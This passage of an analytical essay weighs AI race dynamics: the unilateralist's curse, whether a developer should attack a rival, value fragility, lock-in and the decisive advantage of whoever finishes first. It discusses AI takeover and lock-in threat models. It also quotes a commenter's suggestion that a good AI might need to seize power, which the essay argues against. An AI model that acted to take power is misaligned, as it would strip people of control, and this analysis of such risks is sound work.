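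If neither approach works, teams can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even an arbitrary rule helps. Bostrom and colleagues consider one in which only the tallest person able to act may do so, though they don't expect people to adopt it. Laws, treaties and majority votes are more realistic. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

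These are the chances that the five teams in the example would carry out the harmful attack under different rules:

| Rule | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| **Any team may act alone** | 58% |
| **One team, chosen in advance, decides** | 16% |
| **A majority must agree** | 3% |
| **The teams average their estimates** | 1% |

Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the people able to take an action are often those who already favoured it, since anyone who thought it was wrong had no reason to develop the ability. A vote among states with the means to destroy a foreign data centre might therefore favour destroying it. The vote would also exclude most of the people who would die if the attack led to war.

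The curse can also prevent good outcomes, because a single pessimist can block a treaty that needs every party's signature. Suppose an agreement to slow AI development has a true value of +1 and five governments must sign. With the same errors as before, the chance that at least one refuses is again 58%. People who would rather act alone can reasonably say that their opponents' plans have the same problem. Agreements that take effect once most parties have signed are less vulnerable, though a party that refuses may be the one whose participation matters most.

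### When one person was right

One objection to the principle of conformity is that many people we now admire ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents, he would probably have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this the main case against the principle, arguing that the historical record doesn't support conformity.

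Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak even if his colleagues would not. They also suggest that people in the past were usually too deferential, so the curse may have done some good by pushing them towards the right amount of independence. On this view, whether the principle helps depends on how reluctant people already are to act alone.

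Most governments already hesitate to bomb or sabotage another country's industry, so extra caution about attacking AI projects might be excessive. But the argument for treating a rival as an existential threat is a reason to set that hesitation aside, and anyone who accepts it loses the protection that might have made extra caution unnecessary. Ellsberg is also a poor model for an attacker, because he gave other people information and let them decide what to do about it, while an attacker decides for them.

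The example with five teams leaves out two features of real races. Real teams read the same forecasts and intelligence reports, so their errors are correlated. This reduces the chance that one team will be the only one mistaken, but it makes voting less useful because most teams may be wrong together. Real teams also care about their own success, which can distort their estimates in a direction that averaging will not correct.

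### Judges who stand to gain

A developer that decides whether its rival is too dangerous to exist has a conflict of interest, since it could gain control over the future by deciding that the rival is. In most countries a judge may not hear a case in which she has a financial interest, and the developer's interest is much greater.

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) offers an evolutionary explanation of why people in this position go wrong. Our ancestors sometimes gained by seizing power, and sincerely believing that their group would benefit made this easier. We may have inherited a tendency to believe this whenever power is within reach. Yudkowsky compared it to running on "corrupted hardware". It seems obvious to the people affected that everyone would be better off with them in charge, and they don't feel corrupt.

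He therefore recommended that people not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The rule sounds paradoxical, but an exception for cases where cheating really would help is useless, because everyone who wants power will think the exception applies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that seizing power would be for the best in one case out of 100. Suppose also that people recognize such a case 90% of the time, and that ambition misleads them into seeing the other cases the same way 30% of the time. Out of 10,000 people, each facing one case, 3,060 will believe they should seize power, but only 90 of them will be right. Someone who believes this therefore has only about a 3% chance of being correct. If ambition misled people just 1% of the time, the chance would be about 48%.

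Yudkowsky thought good ends could sometimes justify harmful means. He pointed out that every legal system accepts some risk of jailing innocent people to catch the guilty. He still defended a rule against using harmful means for good ends, because people who allow themselves exceptions do so much harm. Commenters noted that the philosopher R. M. Hare had defended a similar view, in which a perfectly informed archangel could work out the best action in each case while ordinary people should mostly stick to good rules.

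It is unclear how well the evolutionary explanation holds up. One commenter asked whether people in power are more corrupt than others, and whether competition might be the cause. If so, a well-designed AI might face the same pressure, even if it had no inherited taste for power, as Yudkowsky believes. Another commenter wrote that a truly good AI might be forced to take power to keep less moral AIs from getting it. Careful developers make a similar argument about their rivals.

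But the rule doesn't depend on the details of human evolution. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, and two of them soon feared the same about Musk. These people can't all have been right about who was trustworthy. An outsider who knew nothing else about them would have good reason to discount each one's case for being in charge.

The best reply is that if only scrupulous developers follow a rule against seizing power, an unscrupulous one will win. This is a serious problem for a rule that only some people accept, and a good reason to prefer rules that others can enforce. It is a weaker reason for a developer to appoint itself the enforcer, because the developer's opinion of its own scruples is in doubt.

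### When the stakes are too large to think about

Misjudging a probability does more damage when someone multiplies it by an enormous number, such as Bostrom's estimate of how many lives the future could contain. Even a tiny chance of saving that future can then seem to justify an attack. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from zero, so someone who reasons this way can justify nearly anything.

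The calculation also ignores the chance that an attack could itself cause an existential catastrophe. If an attack has a 2% chance of preventing such a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing one, all those future lives count against it. The decision depends on which probability is larger, and the size of the stakes doesn't help determine that. Higher stakes may even make people more confident, since inaction starts to feel irresponsible.

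People who take the danger seriously can reply that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. If a rival's project has a 30% chance of killing everyone, ordinary prudence justifies strong measures, and refusing to act also gambles with everyone's lives. This reply works if good evidence supports the 30%, but not if someone chose the figure to express how worried they were, which is common when there are no past cases to count.

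### How talk can start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no one is seriously racing. People who think in those terms value speed over deliberation and see cooperation with a competitor as helping the other side. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers and politicians should instead describe AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

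A race can start without anyone lying. An official in one country says that their country must win the race to superintelligence. Officials in a second country can't tell whether this is a slogan or a plan, so they ask for money for their own programme in case it is a plan. By the time the first country's intelligence agencies discover the programme and its politicians cite it as proof that they were right, the two countries really are in a race.

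Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this argument to the United States and China in a later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that Americans who insisted it was could help create such a race. AI companies have an interest in this claim, since a government that believes it is in a race will hesitate to impose safety rules on its own companies.

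The effect of talking about a race is hard to measure, because governments do it more when AI improves quickly, and rapid improvement would make them compete harder even if they said nothing. A Chinese planner probably learns more from American chip controls and data centres than from American speeches. If a rival is already racing in secret, avoiding the subject leaves the other side unprepared.

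People who warn that the first superintelligence could dominate the world give governments a reason to fear it, but may also make them want it. Warning that nobody can yet control such a system is less likely to start a race, because it makes the system seem less worth having.

Critch had a related concern about jokes. He had often heard people say that some company should melt all the chip factories as soon as it has the AI to do it. When he asked, many said they hadn't meant it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the speakers are joking, and he thought such remarks would frighten them more as the technology became real.

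Defenders of pivotal acts replied that silence is also dangerous. One argued that someone who, like Critch, hopes no pivotal act will be needed but still gives a 10% chance that one will should want people to examine the options openly for years, because a team that has never discussed them may have to improvise at the last minute. He thought many researchers already kept quiet about their real views for fear of how others would react. His argument for open debate is convincing, but it doesn't justify a developer keeping its actual plans secret, since critics can't examine those.

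### If the rival really is reckless

Suppose the fear is justified, and a developer that has ignored every warning is about to train a system it can't control. Some of the arguments against drastic action are then much weaker. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the case for acting doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number. A threat can't make a team take fewer precautions if it already takes none, but it may make that team speed up, and it may also frighten teams that are more careful.

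The dispute over values also matters less, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the reckless developer's own government. People who want to stop that developer can seek allies almost anywhere, but would have far fewer if they objected to its values instead.

Critch himself accepts force in a case like this. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, and use them if an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. But he objects to AI developers planning to do this themselves. In a later post he imagined many states and companies each building part of such a system, so that none of them controlled it alone. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor all the world's computers, and what would happen to countries that refused. Critch's proposal to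 divide the work makes the plan less frightening to rival developers, but it doesn't remove the coercion.

The unilateralist's curse still applies, because nobody knows at the outset whether the rival is reckless. Suppose that one proposed attack in ten is justified, with a true value of +1, and the other nine each have a value of −1. If any of five teams can act alone, with the same errors as before, they will carry out nearly all of the justified attacks, but 84% of the attacks they carry out will be mistakes. If a majority has to agree, they will still carry out 97% of the justified attacks, and only 22% of the attacks they carry out will be mistakes. Asking for other opinions therefore prevents few justified attacks, even when some rivals are dangerous, provided there is time to ask and the people who answer have not all made the same mistake.

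A competitor can also easily believe that its rival is reckless. The accusation excuses the competitor's own haste, and outsiders usually know too little about either side's safety work to judge whether it is true. But they can learn something from what the accuser is willing to give up. A developer that thinks the technology is too dangerous to build can offer to stop its own project and submit to the same inspections as its rival. If it wants to destroy its rival's data centre and keep its own running, it is asking everyone else to trust it with that technology.

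## How much depends on who finishes first

Drastic action against a rival makes sense only if the rival's values are bad enough to waste most of what the future could be worth, and finishing first would give it enough control to impose them permanently. Without that control, a rival with terrible values would be dangerous in the way that powerful states have always been, while even total control might be tolerable if the rival's values were decent.

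Enmity (e) combines both premises in one number. If someone would refuse to accept an 80% risk of extinction to stop a perfectly careful rival from winning, their enmity is below 0.8 by the break-even calculation.

### If almost any human winner would do

Some people would turn down nearly all such gambles, because they think almost any human winner would leave a far better world than a misaligned AI. A dictator has probably loved someone and enjoyed a meal, and would want at least some people to go on doing so, whereas a misaligned AI might care about nothing that any person values. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's world domination, which would make the case against racing stronger than the paper's own figures suggest. The model of two competing states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel,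 Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by letting the harm from uncontrolled AI exceed everything a state could gain by winning. Otherwise, the model would treat extinction as no worse than subordination to the other state.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is skeptical that a selfish winner would treat other people well. The argument for expecting this is that someone who controls the resources of whole galaxies can satisfy every ordinary appetite with a tiny fraction of them, so even a faint concern for others might decide how the rest is spent. But some people might have selfish wants that never run out, such as endless copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to their own image. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion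 a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. These figures give no sign that great wealth makes people generous, though the comparison is a little unfair to a future dictator, since billionaires still compete with each other for status and power.

How bad a selfish winner would be also depends on a moral question. A ruler might spend 99% of the available resources on monuments and leave 1% to billions of people who live freely and happily. If the value of the future levels off once a large population has good lives, this future is nearly as good as any other, and e is close to 0. If value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people use well, the same future is worth about 1% of what it could have been, and e is 0.99 for a team that would have used everything well.

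### If the future is easy to spoil

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that small errors in values can ruin everything. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, which might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. He was worried about minds that lack something nearly every person has. Foreign generals and rival chief executives also feel boredom, so the essay is a much better reason to fear misaligned AI than to fear another group of humans.

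Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, extend the worry to human societies. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war and a restored natural world, and list ways it could still miss most of the available value. Its people might own conscious digital minds and treat them as tools. They might fill the world with blissful beings that understand nothing, when knowledge and friendship also matter, or make the opposite mistake. They might stay in one solar system when total happiness is what counts. They might not notice any of these failures, just as many people in slave-owning societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

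They illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth 0.48 or more. A future can do well on four factors and still be nearly worthless because the fifth is close to 0.

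The model applies to both sides, so it supports high enmity only if the team has some reason to think it would do better than its rival. If both are equally likely to get each factor right, each can expect to achieve 0.03, and e is zero. Suppose instead that the team averages 0.6 on each factor and the rival averages 0.5. With one factor, the rival's success is worth 0.5/0.6 as much as the team's, so e is about 0.17. With five independent factors, the ratio is (0.5/0.6)⁵, or 0.40, and e rises to 0.6. With ten, e is 0.84. Small advantages in judgement therefore add up to a large difference, provided they are real and the team has them on every factor.

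Even then, the team's victory would be worth only 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, in the five-factor case. Having the team win instead of the rival gains about 0.05, while improving the team's future could gain up to 0.92. Someone who believes value is this fragile should spend far more effort on how a winner would make decisions than on which of the two wins.

The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, since people could easily create more suffering than happiness. If a rival were much more likely to do this, e could be higher than the model allows, even above 1. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that even a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be wonderful for everyone in it.

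Whether such a future counts as a catastrophe depends on how value grows with scale. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear views, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. They estimate that people could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future. Someone with a linear view should also prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia, a conclusion many people can't accept.

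One way to avoid this is to hold that value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most such views are still demanding. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to approach it, so the view is linear in practice. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a little suffering can cancel much of a good future. They find the remaining views implausible. But someone sure they would take the guaranteed utopia may reasonably trust that judgement more than the theory. That person shouldn't call a rival's victory an existential catastrophe merely because the rival would leave distant galaxies empty.

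### When rivals change their minds or make deals

If a rival later adopted better values, its success could turn out better than its present values suggest. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read early drafts of its essay expected this even of a global dictator. They thought a dictator advised by a superintelligence would work out what was really valuable and then pursue it. Suppose there is a 60% chance of this, and the future is worth only 0.1 otherwise. The rival's success is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and e falls from 0.9 to 0.36.

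Forethought doubts that the chance is that high. People with different values agree today about things like health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can produce any kind of life, someone who values only pleasure will want a world that someone who values achievement would hate. Forethought compares moral reflection to people walking from one spot in different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. A ruler might also choose, as politicians usually do, advisers that never question the ruler's basic beliefs.

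The nature of morality doesn't support the argument either. Moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, if they exist, may seem so strange that a ruler who learned them would ignore them. If they don't exist, nothing obvious would lead rulers with different starting points to the same conclusion.

These are good reasons to doubt that a dictator would find the best possible future. For enmity to be low, though, the rival only has to do about as well as the other team, whose leaders are just as likely to be incurious or to prefer agreeable advisers.

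Deals could lower enmity without anyone changing their mind. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, each gets nearly everything it wants. Groups can also share the same resources. One that values bliss and one that values wisdom might create a society whose members have both. MacAskill once thought the future, if humanity survived, would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

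Deals help least when both sides want the same resources for incompatible uses. Forethought describes two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Each has less to trade with the other than with an environmentalist. Two governments that both want to spread their own way of life to every galaxy would be in the same position, even if they looked similar to an outsider.

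Threats can make bargaining harmful. If only one side cares about animals, the other can threaten to torture them unless it gets what it wants. If it carries out such threats even rarely, the damage could outweigh the gains from honest trade for anyone who thinks suffering counts for more than happiness. Forethought isn't sure that rival groups could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

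A loser also needs something to bargain with. If the winner controls everything, it has no reason to trade, and the loser gets only what the winner chooses to give. Concentrating power also makes it less likely that anyone who holds it has the right values. If one person in a hundred has them, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random has about a 10% chance of including one, while a group of a thousand almost certainly does. Deals can therefore be expected to make a rival's victory less bad only if the rival's control is incomplete.

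### Keeping the choice open

On another view, the winner's present values matter less than whether other people keep enough power to correct its mistakes. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, his series of essays concludes that society should aim for what he calls "viatopia", a temporary state in which it can still steer itself towards a near-best future, instead of settling on one ideal in advance.

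As an invented example, suppose a future in which power stays shared is worth 0.5 on average, and one that a single group locks in is worth 0.05. A team thinks there is an 80% chance that it would keep power shared if it won, and a 40% chance that its rival would. The team's success is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41 and the rival's is worth 0.23, so e is 1 − 0.23/0.41 = 0.44. If the team admits that its own figure is only 50%, e falls to 0.16. If instead an agreement raises the rival's figure to 70%, e falls to 0.11. Neither change requires either side to adopt the other's values.

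The weakness of this view is that sharing power isn't enough to produce a good outcome. A majority can ban the things a minority values most. If groups compete hard enough, whoever expands fastest may end up with everything, without anyone having chosen that outcome. Some decisions are also hard to reverse even without a dictator. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the first settlers of other star systems could claim almost all the resources that will ever be within reach.

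The view also assumes that the winner could make its values permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make this technically possible. Today, people who want to preserve a set of values have to rely on successors, who may misunderstand those values or want something else. An AI system could store an exact record of the values, keep many copies in different places and compare them to catch errors. AI systems that don't die or gradually change their views could then run the institutions that enforce those values. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such institutions could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

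This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that tyranny always ends, but it doesn't show that lock-in is likely. The institution would first need enough power to defend itself against everyone else, and its founders would need to have solved alignment well enough to keep the enforcers loyal. A rival that managed only part of this might rule for a century but not forever.

### Does finishing first bring control?

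Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the classic argument that much depends on who finishes first. He compares how long a project takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence with how far ahead it is of its nearest competitor. If the transition takes weeks and the lead is six months, the leader will have a superintelligence while everyone else is still short of human level, and can use it to stop them from catching up. If the transition takes ten years, several projects will probably go through it together. If the transition and the lead both last months, either outcome is possible.

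A long lead in an important technology hasn't always let a country dominate the world. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and never came close to world domination. Bostrom would answer that a country could do far more in four years with a superintelligence than with a small stock of bombs, because a superintelligence could improve every other technology, including the means of preventing anyone else from building one.

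Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the argument moves too quickly from being first to being dominant. People who want to race often seem to imagine a threshold level of AI that lets a country dominate a rival just one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that progress may be smoother, so that a country with level-30 systems could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Being first would then give little advantage unless the winner was also far ahead.

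They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies with many uses, which suggests that countries rarely turn such advances into military dominance quickly. A better drone design is no help in battle until factories have built the drone in large numbers, and robotics has improved more slowly than software. Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of racing against a careful rival from 4 to 3 in their version of the prisoner's dilemma. This equals the payoff when neither side races, so racing is no longer the better choice in every case. The figures only rank the outcomes, and because these two are ranked exactly equal, a modest doubt about dominance is enough to remove the dilemma.

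Fearon's doubts about disabling a nuclear deterrent matter because a country can't dominate others that can still destroy its cities. He also questions whether anyone can reason usefully about a system that, by definition, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, a comparison adapted from other writers.

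The gorilla comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it can't show that domination is likely. A superintelligence still faces physical obstacles, such as finding a submarine in a very large ocean, and its opponent may have AI that is only a few months less advanced. Fearon's case is strongest in the first year or two after one country pulls ahead, before that country has had time to build new weapons, and weakens the longer the lead lasts.

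### How long leads last

The top American companies have held short leads over one another, as their almost simultaneous releases in November showed, and Chinese developers are not far behind. But a company's actual lead could be longer than its public one, because companies keep some of their best models for internal use.

Followers have several advantages. Each improvement from more data and computing power costs more than the last, so the leader pays more to move ahead than others pay to catch up. A follower can also buy access to the leader's model like any other customer and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Restricting access would make this harder but reduce the leader's sales.

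Theft could quickly erase a company's lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, on which a company at level 5 can withstand the most serious operations of the best-equipped states. They report that people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and that these companies could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. If a state can copy the leader's model whenever it likes, the leader's software advantage may last only as long as the theft takes.

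But someone who steals a model doesn't get the leader's chips or researchers, and still needs enough computing power to run the model and enough skill to improve it. If the leader is improving its systems very quickly, the copy may be badly out of date by the time it is working. Espionage therefore does less to close the gap when progress is fast, which is the situation the argument for a decisive advantage is about.

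### What self-improvement does to a lead

Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think that past leads are a poor guide to future ones. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a wider gap between leader and follower would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, and his mathematics can be used to estimate how wide the gap could become.

Economists often model self-improvement with the equation

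dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A rises to infinity by a fixed date. No one expects this to happen literally, but a leader on such a curve could leave behind a rival that was only a day late. A model like this makes any lead look decisive.

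Ord objects that improvement doesn't happen continuously. An AI system has to design a successor, which people or machines then have to train before it can do anything. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, and capability can't become infinite however much each one adds. For capability to become infinite, the cycles would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit. In an example from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that AI took two years to double the speed of computers, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

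Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly reach a minimum. Designing a better system of instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, but the gains from this alone soon run out. Better methods for training the model take months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

The floor limits how far ahead a leader can get. A team that is three months ahead can complete only as many extra generations as fit into three months. If each generation is 30% more capable than the last, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are as follows:

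| Time per generation | Generations ahead | Leader's capability compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
| **Three months** | 1 | 1.3 times |
| **One month** | 3 | 2.2 times |
| **One week** | 13 | 30 times |

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, dominating a rival takes a lead of fifteen levels. If each generation was one level, a three-month lead would be enough only if generations took about six days. Such a pace isn't impossible, but predicting it is a much stronger claim than predicting that AI will speed up AI research.

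The gap may also be temporary. Ord expects growth to accelerate as AI takes over the research, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off as it approaches some limit in chips, algorithms or training data. A follower that isn't stopped will reach the same limit about three months after the leader, unless the limit depends on something the leader has more of, such as computing power. The leader would have to turn its advantage into lasting control within those three months. This makes the speed of factories and armies matter more, and AI is least able to speed those up.

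The kind of improvement also matters. Many models of self-improvement measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, which determines how many artificial researchers a company can run. But Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks whose answers are hard to check. Planning a war and governing a conquered country are probably such tasks.

Evidence about self-improvement so far comes mostly from the companies, including the internal data behind METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That speed-up needn't lengthen Anthropic's lead, because rivals also use AI to write code, and Anthropic sells them access to its models. If a follower speeds up by the same amount at the same time, the gap in capability stays the same size but the follower crosses it sooner, so a three-month lead shrinks to about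 seven weeks. Self-improvement lengthens a lead only when the leader benefits first, which gives companies that want a lead a reason to keep their best models to themselves.

Fast self-improvement also makes it more likely that nobody wins the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a group can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, which is harder when development is rapid. A rival is therefore most likely to lose control under the same conditions that would give it the largest lead.

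### Evidence that would settle the matter

Experiments could test some of the claims about convergence, though not whether a future with fewer galaxies is a catastrophe. Researchers could give people with opposed values the same AI adviser and see whether they still disagreed after it had corrected their factual errors, and whether those who changed their minds also acted differently. Agreement would be weak evidence that a dictator would converge with anyone, because the volunteers would have little to lose. Lasting disagreement would be stronger evidence that a dictator would not.

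It is easier to find out whether a rival plans to share power. A government or company could say in advance who would control its most powerful systems and who could overrule its leaders, and let outsiders check. A refusal would be some reason to raise the estimate of e, but only a weak one if the other side had also refused.

The premise about control depends on measurable things. Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. Regulators could also ask how much better a company's internal models are than its public ones, and hire skilled hackers to try to steal the internal models. Growth figures alone would be misleading. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual equation would predict infinite capability, but Ord shows that growth could follow this pattern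 forever without reaching infinity. If a developer needs three months to produce each new generation, a three-month lead can put it only one generation ahead, however steep its growth looks.

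## Does competition make people and companies take more risk?

The race models predict that competitors will cut precautions when doing so improves their chance of winning. Researchers have looked for this behavior in experiments with paid volunteers and in role-playing games. There is also evidence from AI companies, mainly their safety policies and what the companies and their former employees say about them. But nobody has been able to observe the same developer both with and without a rival.

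### An experiment with paid players

The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the step-by-step race model in *To regulate or not*. They matched people in pairs online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran an imaginary company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe one, which took them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average.

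Unsafe moves also earned more points right away. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 points, worth £2, for the player who had gone furthest by the end. Players who tied split the prize.

A winner who had made only unsafe moves had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had made unsafe moves half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

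Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe moves after the first round | Players from South Africa |
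|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| **60%** | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| **90%** | 136 | 56% | 43% |

The researchers added the 10% group later, after players in the first two groups had not behaved as the model predicted. People in the new group made more unsafe moves, and a simple comparison suggests this wasn't chance. But the three groups played on different dates and came from different mixes of countries. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

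The rules made a little recklessness very profitable, which helps explain why a 90% risk didn't frighten people more. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival makes only safe moves. A player who does the same gets half the prize, or 50 points. A player who makes one unsafe move wins the whole prize, with a risk of losing it of only a ninth of 90%, or 10%, so the prize is worth 90 points on average. If the rival also makes one unsafe move, the tie is worth 45 points on average, and making a second unsafe move raises this to 80. Ignoring the small payments for each round, a player gains by making one more unsafe move than the rival until nearly every move is unsafe. The same undercutting drives safety down in the 2013 model.

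### What seemed to make players unsafe

The experiment's write-up takes its title from findings in analyses that the researchers hadn't planned. Players seemed to respond to their rivals' moves. After a player made a safe move, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. For a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of playing unsafe, that means a chance of about 65%.

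The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers had registered another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that analysis, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to play unsafe next. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for players' first-round moves. When a player's own last move had been unsafe and the rival's safe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

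The rules also gave players who were behind a reason besides fear to be unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so players who expected to lose could collect the higher pay for unsafe moves without risk. Some may have been trying to catch up, while others had perhaps given up on the prize. A real company that falls behind might still face this risk, because its unsafe system could cause an accident.

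Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns don't establish causes, since each move depends on everything both players did earlier. A more basic limitation is that the experiment varied the risk but gave every player a rival, so it can't show that competition made people more reckless than they would have been alone.

The two researchers also review more direct evidence from other experiments. In contests, people often take more risk when this improves their performance relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the rewards. The effect also depends on the details of the contest and on whether people have won or lost before. So it is reasonable to expect competition to increase risk-taking in many settings, but these contests didn't involve a technology that could harm everyone.

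### A private loss and a shared disaster

In the experiment, a setback wiped out only the winner's earnings, but an AI disaster could destroy what every competitor has and kill people who were never in the race.

This difference could make people behave better or worse. Suppose a player's unsafe moves create a 10% chance of losing 100 points. The player bears the whole expected loss of 10 points. If the setback also destroyed 100 of the rival's points, the total expected loss would be 20 points, but a selfish player would still count only 10. Competitors who care only about themselves would therefore take more risk than is good for them as a group. A player who cared about the rival might become more careful, but nobody in the experiment faced that choice.

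If a disaster would hurt everyone, the loser also cares how cautious the winner is. But in the experiment, a setback for the winner made no difference to the loser's payoff. This resembles an enmity of 1 in the 2013 model, so the experiment reproduces one of the most dangerous kinds of race. It can't show whether people would take less risk if they expected to share in a rival's success, as proposals such as the windfall clause assume.

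The players also stood to lose only a few pounds. People who gamble freely with a £2 prize might be much more cautious with their own lives, but executives and officials may never feel the risk to other people as vividly as a player feels the loss of a prize.

### Playing governments and companies

Role-playing games include more of what real leaders have to think about, but they are less tightly controlled than an experiment. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two others play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu.

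Each turn covers about two years. In a turn, each team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, and it can keep these decisions secret. All teams act at the same time, and a facilitator works out the results. Teams gradually unlock more advanced AI, and the most advanced level would change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys a system at that level, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

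Most games had between 8 and 12 players. The groups included staff from AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as university students. Another five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people are already worried about AI. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

In the games, the companies almost always ended up in a race when their research was public. Their players told governments how much AI safety mattered, but often neglected it when assigning their own researchers. Some ignored it until the last moment, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Teams often stole research, and a team that was falling behind sometimes attacked the leader. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

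No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew and cared about the dangers. Some teams did pause before reaching that level, and their games often turned out better. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety.

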